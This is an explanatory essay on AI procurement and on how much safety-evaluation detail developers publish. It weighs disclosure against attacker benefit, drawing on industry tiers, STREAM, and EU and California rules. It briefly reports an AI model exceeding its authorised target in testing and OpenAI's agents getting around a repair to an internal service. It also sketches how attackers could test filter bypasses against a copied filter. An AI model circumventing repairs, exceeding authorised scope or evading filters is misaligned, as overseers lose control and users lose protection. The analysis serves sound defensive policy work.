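A contract with a reseller can't keep a model available after the provider has decided to retire it. If the provider gives 60 days' notice and the reseller takes the five business days that the GSA clause allows for passing that notice on, the agency has about 53 days to choose a replacement, test it and switch.

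A buyer can sometimes keep using a retired model for longer by moving to another host. Cohere retired command-r-03-2024 from its own service in September 2025, but AWS Bedrock kept serving it until August 2026. The buyer would have to test the product again, because the new host's filters and settings may differ. A buyer may also not notice that a model has been retired. Groq, another host, automatically sends requests for some older Llama models to newer ones, so the customer's software keeps working with a model the customer hasn't tested.

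Keeping an old version can be more dangerous than updating. A customer with a contract for a fixed version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have kept its old test results, but also a model that often went beyond its authorised target when OpenAI later tested it without production safeguards. Contracts for fixed versions should therefore let the buyer move to a newer version early without penalty.

Small buyers may not get any of these terms. GSA could impose its clause because it buys for much of the federal government, and it still made large concessions. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that the government has to balance protecting its information against the risk of driving vendors away. A town with a few dozen chatbot accounts brings a provider much less business, so the provider can refuse to change its standard contract.

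The town could join with other public bodies to negotiate common terms, or buy from a reseller that has already accepted them. If neither is possible, it should choose a product that offers fixed snapshots, pay monthly rather than sign for three years, and avoid making the chatbot the only way to get a service. The town can then leave without the provider's agreement.

Buyers also need staff who can test the new version when they get notice of a model change. If a benefits officer takes six minutes to check each answer, a 200-question acceptance test takes 20 hours. Five model changes a year would take 100 hours, which a town could plan for. But if it has assigned nobody to the work, 30 days' notice will pass without a test, and residents will use a version the town hasn't checked.

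## Does publishing evaluation details help attackers?

A buyer who can't negotiate special terms has to rely on what the developer publishes, and developers withhold some evaluation details because attackers can read system cards too. OpenAI gives this as one reason for keeping its fuller report on GPT-6 Astra's safeguards internal. It is a much better reason for withholding some details than others. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that a test had 300 questions, but could copy the prompts that got past a filter.

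### What each detail gives away

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a March 2025 brief from an industry body for frontier developers, sorts the details of biology evaluations into three tiers. It recommends that developers publish some details, share others only with trusted networks of officials, researchers and other developers, and keep the rest among the few organisations that can deal with the risk. The table applies these tiers to the details a reader might want from any evaluation.

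| Detail | What a reader can check with it | What an attacker could gain | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline results | Whether the model improved or reached a warning level | Which model is most useful | Everyone |
| General method and sample size | How much the result proves | Very little | Everyone |
| One example question | How hard and how relevant the test is | Little, if the developer removes hazardous parts | Everyone |
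| Full threat model | Whether the test measures a realistic danger | Ideas about which plan to try | Trusted networks |
| Elicitation techniques | Whether the testers tried hard enough | Ways to get more out of the model | Trusted networks |
| Private test questions | Whether the questions and answers are sound | Hazardous knowledge, in some fields | Developer, evaluators and security officials |
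| Successful attacks on safeguards | How serious a weakness is | A method to copy | The same few, until somebody repairs the weakness |
| Exact safeguard settings | Whether the product has the protection described | Where a filter stops looking | No tier given |

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how, and which part of the work an AI model could help with. Publishing its general outline is usually harmless. For example, a developer can say it worries about a small group with undergraduate science training and a modest budget without listing the steps the group would take.

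A report can also describe safeguard settings at two levels of detail. Readers need to know whether the biology filter was on during a test. Few need the exact score at which the filter blocks a request, and an attacker would learn more from that score.

### What an attacker could learn

The Forum wants developers to share a detail more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so won't spread dangerous knowledge or draw attention to a dangerous possibility.

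An exact copy of a filter would be particularly useful to an attacker. Suppose it takes 5,000 attempts to find a request that gets past the filter, and the provider closes any account after 50 blocked requests. An attacker who uses the live service needs about 100 accounts, and the provider may notice the pattern. With a copy of the filter, the attacker can make all 5,000 attempts in private.

Researchers saw a related effect with Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news articles. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, report that once a detector had filtered out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of them. They consider this a reason not to make such detectors freely available.

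Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that publication helps attackers of middling ability the most, because experts could have made the discovery themselves and beginners can't apply it. Who benefits also depends on the form of publication. A written description of a scaffold might help a competent programmer, whereas the finished software could help almost anyone with an account.

Published results can show attackers which model to choose. For example, an attacker who read Irregular's hacking results would prefer Astra to its predecessor, but they could learn much the same from OpenAI's advertising. A report that a capable model has weak safeguards is more sensitive, because companies don't advertise weak safeguards.

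The Forum's advice on such reports isn't entirely consistent. It says evaluators should name a tested model if the public can already use it, because outside experts can then help reduce the risk. Elsewhere it says they should not reveal that a particular model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. These recommendations conflict when an evaluator finds such a weakness in a public model.

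The Forum's brief cites no case of an attacker using a published evaluation, but this is weak evidence either way. People who misuse a model rarely explain what they read beforehand, and a provider that finds a jailbreak in its logs can't easily tell whether the user got it from a report, copied it from a friend or found it by trial and error. Developers have also held back the details most likely to help attackers. The lack of known cases could mean that those details were never very dangerous, or that withholding them worked.

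### What secrecy can hide

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for publishing more evaluation details, and propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. They think detailed reports would help governments avoid both too much and too little caution, and would let other researchers find mistakes and improve the tests. Some of the paper's authors work at METR and SecureBio, which test models for developers.

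A model may score low on a dangerous-capability test because it lacks the ability, because the testers did too little to bring it out, or because safeguards blocked the answers. These causes have very different implications for what an attacker could do, but a reader who sees only the score can't tell them apart.

Changes to a familiar test can also mislead readers. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice biology benchmark into open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. This may well have improved the test, but the new scores are not comparable with the old ones, because a model can no longer guess by picking from a list. McCaslin and colleagues say developers sometimes make such changes without explaining them clearly.

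Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. McCaslin and colleagues mention the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. This doesn't show that any AI developer has done something similar, but when a developer withholds a method and cites security, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting the public or hiding a badly designed test.

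Attackers can't use most of the details that expose a poor test, so security is a weak reason to leave them out. These details include the number of questions, the number of runs, the margin of error, and how often the graders agreed.

### The comparison with software security

People who favour openness often borrow their arguments from software security. One is Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By the same reasoning, a provider shouldn't rely on keeping its filter's workings secret, because attackers can find out a lot by trying it.

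But Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for designing a system, and AISI's tests suggest that today's safeguards don't meet it. A model also has no key that the provider can change after a leak. Until safeguards improve, hiding their exact settings may at least slow attackers down.

The principle applies better to the tests than to the safeguards. A tester can publish the method, the scoring rules and the sample size, and keep only the questions secret. The questions work like a key, because the tester can replace them if they leak.

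Another idea from software security is coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why this often helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy would not have protected users for long.

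Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that openness brings smaller security benefits in AI research, because many misuses of AI exploit ordinary human habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. A software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice, and software that checked every call for fakes would be expensive, intrude on privacy and sometimes flag real callers.

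They also describe a dispute from 2003, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. He came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete repair was to replace the building's master-key system.

The paper is about AI research in general and predates most system cards, so it doesn't settle what developers should publish about evaluations. A system card can contain both kinds of finding. A jailbreak for a hosted model is fairly similar to a software flaw because the provider can change the model for all its customers, so publishing the method after a repair is reasonable. Knowledge about dangerous viruses is more like the master key, because a provider can stop its own model from sharing it but can't quickly give everyone a vaccine. Developers have good reason to leave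 that knowledge out permanently, even if they publish the score.

Researchers sometimes defend publication by saying that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every researcher could use it, and they suggest asking instead what rule the whole field should follow.

### How quickly can a provider repair a model?

Providers can fix some faults within days, as OpenAI did when it restored the old version of GPT-4o. But restoring an old version removes only the faults that the new one introduced, and many jailbreaks work on both.

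A quick repair may also be incomplete. OpenAI's agents got around the repair to an internal service on the day the company finished it. Similarly, suppose a provider's filter blocks a published jailbreak and 90% of its possible rewordings. If an attacker tries 30 rewordings and each has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The real chance may be lower because similar rewordings tend to fail together, but the filter is still much weaker than a software patch that removes a flaw.

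A more thorough repair may require further training, and the provider then has to check that the training hasn't weakened something else. If the model's weights are open, the provider can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

Some jailbreaks work on models from several companies. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared system for sending reports of flaws to everyone affected, legal protection for researchers, and disclosure programmes modelled on bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report faults. *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, by Cohen and Sherrets, supports adapting methods from software security to AI. Both work for HackerOne, which sells bug-bounty services and would probably benefit.

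A flaw that affects several providers makes it harder to choose a publication date. Suppose three providers need 5, 20 and 90 days to repair the same weakness. If a researcher publishes the attack method on day 5, attackers can use it against the slowest provider for another 85 days. If the researcher waits until day 90, customers of all three spend months relying on safeguard results they might otherwise have questioned. The researcher could instead issue a public warning on day 5 that leaves out the method and the names of the unrepaired models, which would alert customers without helping attackers much.

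The deadline for sharing details can't depend only on a repair, because some models will never get one. The Forum suggests sharing details of a weakness more widely after a repair or after a fixed period, such as 12 months. In software, the delay is often only about a month, according to Aaron Gokaslan, a researcher whom Shevlane and Dafoe interviewed. A longer delay makes sense if models are harder to repair, but new models come out every few months, so a buyer might learn about a weakness only after replacing the model that had it.

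### Where STREAM and the Forum disagree

STREAM has 28 criteria, and a report gets one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing otherwise. The report must contain the information itself, so a developer gets no credit for details that appear only in another paper. Among other things, STREAM asks for:

- the exact version tested and the safeguards that were on
- the number of questions, and how somebody checked the answers
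- the number of runs and the uncertainty in the result
- what result would have changed the developer's conclusion
- how long people had to interpret the results before release.

The last item would help buyers spot rushed work, such as the three- and four-day tests of Astra.

STREAM measures the quality of the report, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it fully. A full description also lets readers see that the test is bad.

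To protect hazardous details, developers can black out large parts of an example question without losing points, as long as readers can still see how complex the question is. In STREAM's own example, the developer removes the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps but keeps the form of the question and says its difficulty is about average.

If a developer has to leave out more, it can show the details to an independent body such as AISI, which then provides a statement for the report. This should be practical, since *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details with such bodies. A statement that the body has seen the method gives readers much weaker assurance than a statement that it thinks the method supports the conclusion.

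The Forum agrees with STREAM that developers should publish an example question, human results for comparison and the limitations of a study. They differ most over elicitation. STREAM asks developers to describe it in enough detail for readers to judge it. The Forum would share the details only within trusted networks, so the public might learn just how many hours the testers spent, or that the model had tools. The Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted to publish more, but says there wasn't enough agreement.

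STREAM's argument for disclosure is stronger for ordinary techniques. OpenAI told developers which two settings had tripled its ARC-AGI-3 score, so hiding similar settings used in a safety test would withhold from readers what any attacker could learn elsewhere. The Forum's argument for withholding details is stronger when testers have trained a model on hazardous material, because a detailed description could help someone repeat the training on an open-weight model.

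The Forum also lets developers vary the amount of detail with the result. Some experts want developers to publish more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. If the model has the ability, the developer may publish little more than an overall risk level. This is sensible for the capability test, but it gives readers the least information about the models whose safeguards matter most. The developer of such a model should at least publish strong evidence that its safeguards work, or have an independent reviewer confirm that they do.

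### What the EU and California let developers remove

The EU and California both let developers shorten or redact what they publish. The safety chapter of the EU's Code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), calls for developers to publish a summary of the Model Report if needed to assess or reduce the largest risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their protections if published. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

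The EU's AI Office can see much more than the public. If asked, a developer that signed the Code of Practice must give the office a detailed description of its evaluations, including the results, and it must keep the documents for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also suggests securely giving the office test data and code to show that results are reproducible. If the office has the staff, it might therefore be able to repeat a test whose details the public never sees.

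*California SB 53* (2025) lets large developers redact their published risk summaries where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

A reader in California should therefore be able to see that something is missing, whereas the EU Code's rule on public summaries doesn't require developers to mark what they removed. The difference may be smaller in practice, because California requires only summaries. A developer could probably leave out an awkward detail without calling it a redaction, although the law also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

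Under both sets of rules, developers can also remove details for commercial reasons. A new scaffold may be worth hiding from competitors even if it would be useless to an attacker. So a redaction doesn't necessarily mean the missing detail is dangerous.

### Test questions in the training data

Published test questions can leak into the training data of later models, as can questions sent through an API. If a model has memorised a share f of the questions, and would get a share s right without memorising any, it will score f + (1 − f)s. For example, a model that would otherwise score 50% but has memorised a quarter of the questions will score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%.

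A leak can change an evaluation's conclusion. In one of STREAM's examples, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. The model above would score below 60% without the leak and above it with the leak. Here the leak makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which wastes money but is fairly safe, whereas a leaked refusal test makes a model look safer than it is.

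Testers can detect a leak by publishing only some of their questions. If a tester publishes a random 200 of its 400 questions and keeps the rest secret, the model in the example would score 62.5% on the published half and 50% on the secret half. Without a leak, a gap this large would occur only about 1% of the time.

Evaluators can also put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in every file of questions. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists respect for canary strings among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound. But the string doesn't help if someone copies a question to another website without it, or if a developer doesn't search for it.

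Publishing one example question, as the Forum recommends, carries very little risk of this kind, because one question is about 2% of a 48-question test.

### What an ordinary buyer still can't check

Developers don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, but every compromise leaves some buyers without evidence they need.

| Compromise | What the buyer gets | What the buyer can't check |
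|---|---|---|
| Summary | Main results and a general description of the method | Whether the details support the results |
| Delayed release | Full details after a repair or a fixed period | Whether the current product has an unpublished weakness |
| Private test set | Scores, the method and perhaps one example | Whether the questions are correct and resemble the buyer's own use |
| Access for vetted reviewers | The reviewers' conclusions | The evidence behind them, or what the reviewers didn't see |
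| Access for vetted buyers | Details under a confidentiality agreement, if the buyer qualifies | Everything in those details, if the buyer doesn't qualify |

Vetted reviewers are probably the best compromise for a small buyer, who couldn't judge a full biology evaluation. The buyer needs to know what access the reviewers had and whether the developer could change what they wrote. For example, METR disclosed that OpenAI's staff had to approve its text on GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can decide how much weight to give the report.

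Access for vetted buyers mostly helps large customers. A bank with its own security team might persuade a provider to show it the results of attacks on the safeguards, but a small town probably couldn't. The Forum lists officials, researchers, other developers and important vendors among the possible members of a trusted network, but doesn't mention customers. Confidentiality agreements can also stop buyers from comparing what they learned, so each may have to discover the same problem separately.

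Delayed release works well for tests that developers no longer use. If OpenAI published the safe parts of the flawed protein-design test it has decided to retire, outsiders could look for other mistakes and judge how carefully the company builds its tests. A buyer choosing a product today would still have to wait for evidence about current tests.

Even a small buyer can reasonably ask which version the developer tested, when, with which safeguards, on how many questions and with how many failures. The answers don't reveal how to break the product. A seller who withholds any of them on security grounds should be able to explain how an attacker could use that information.
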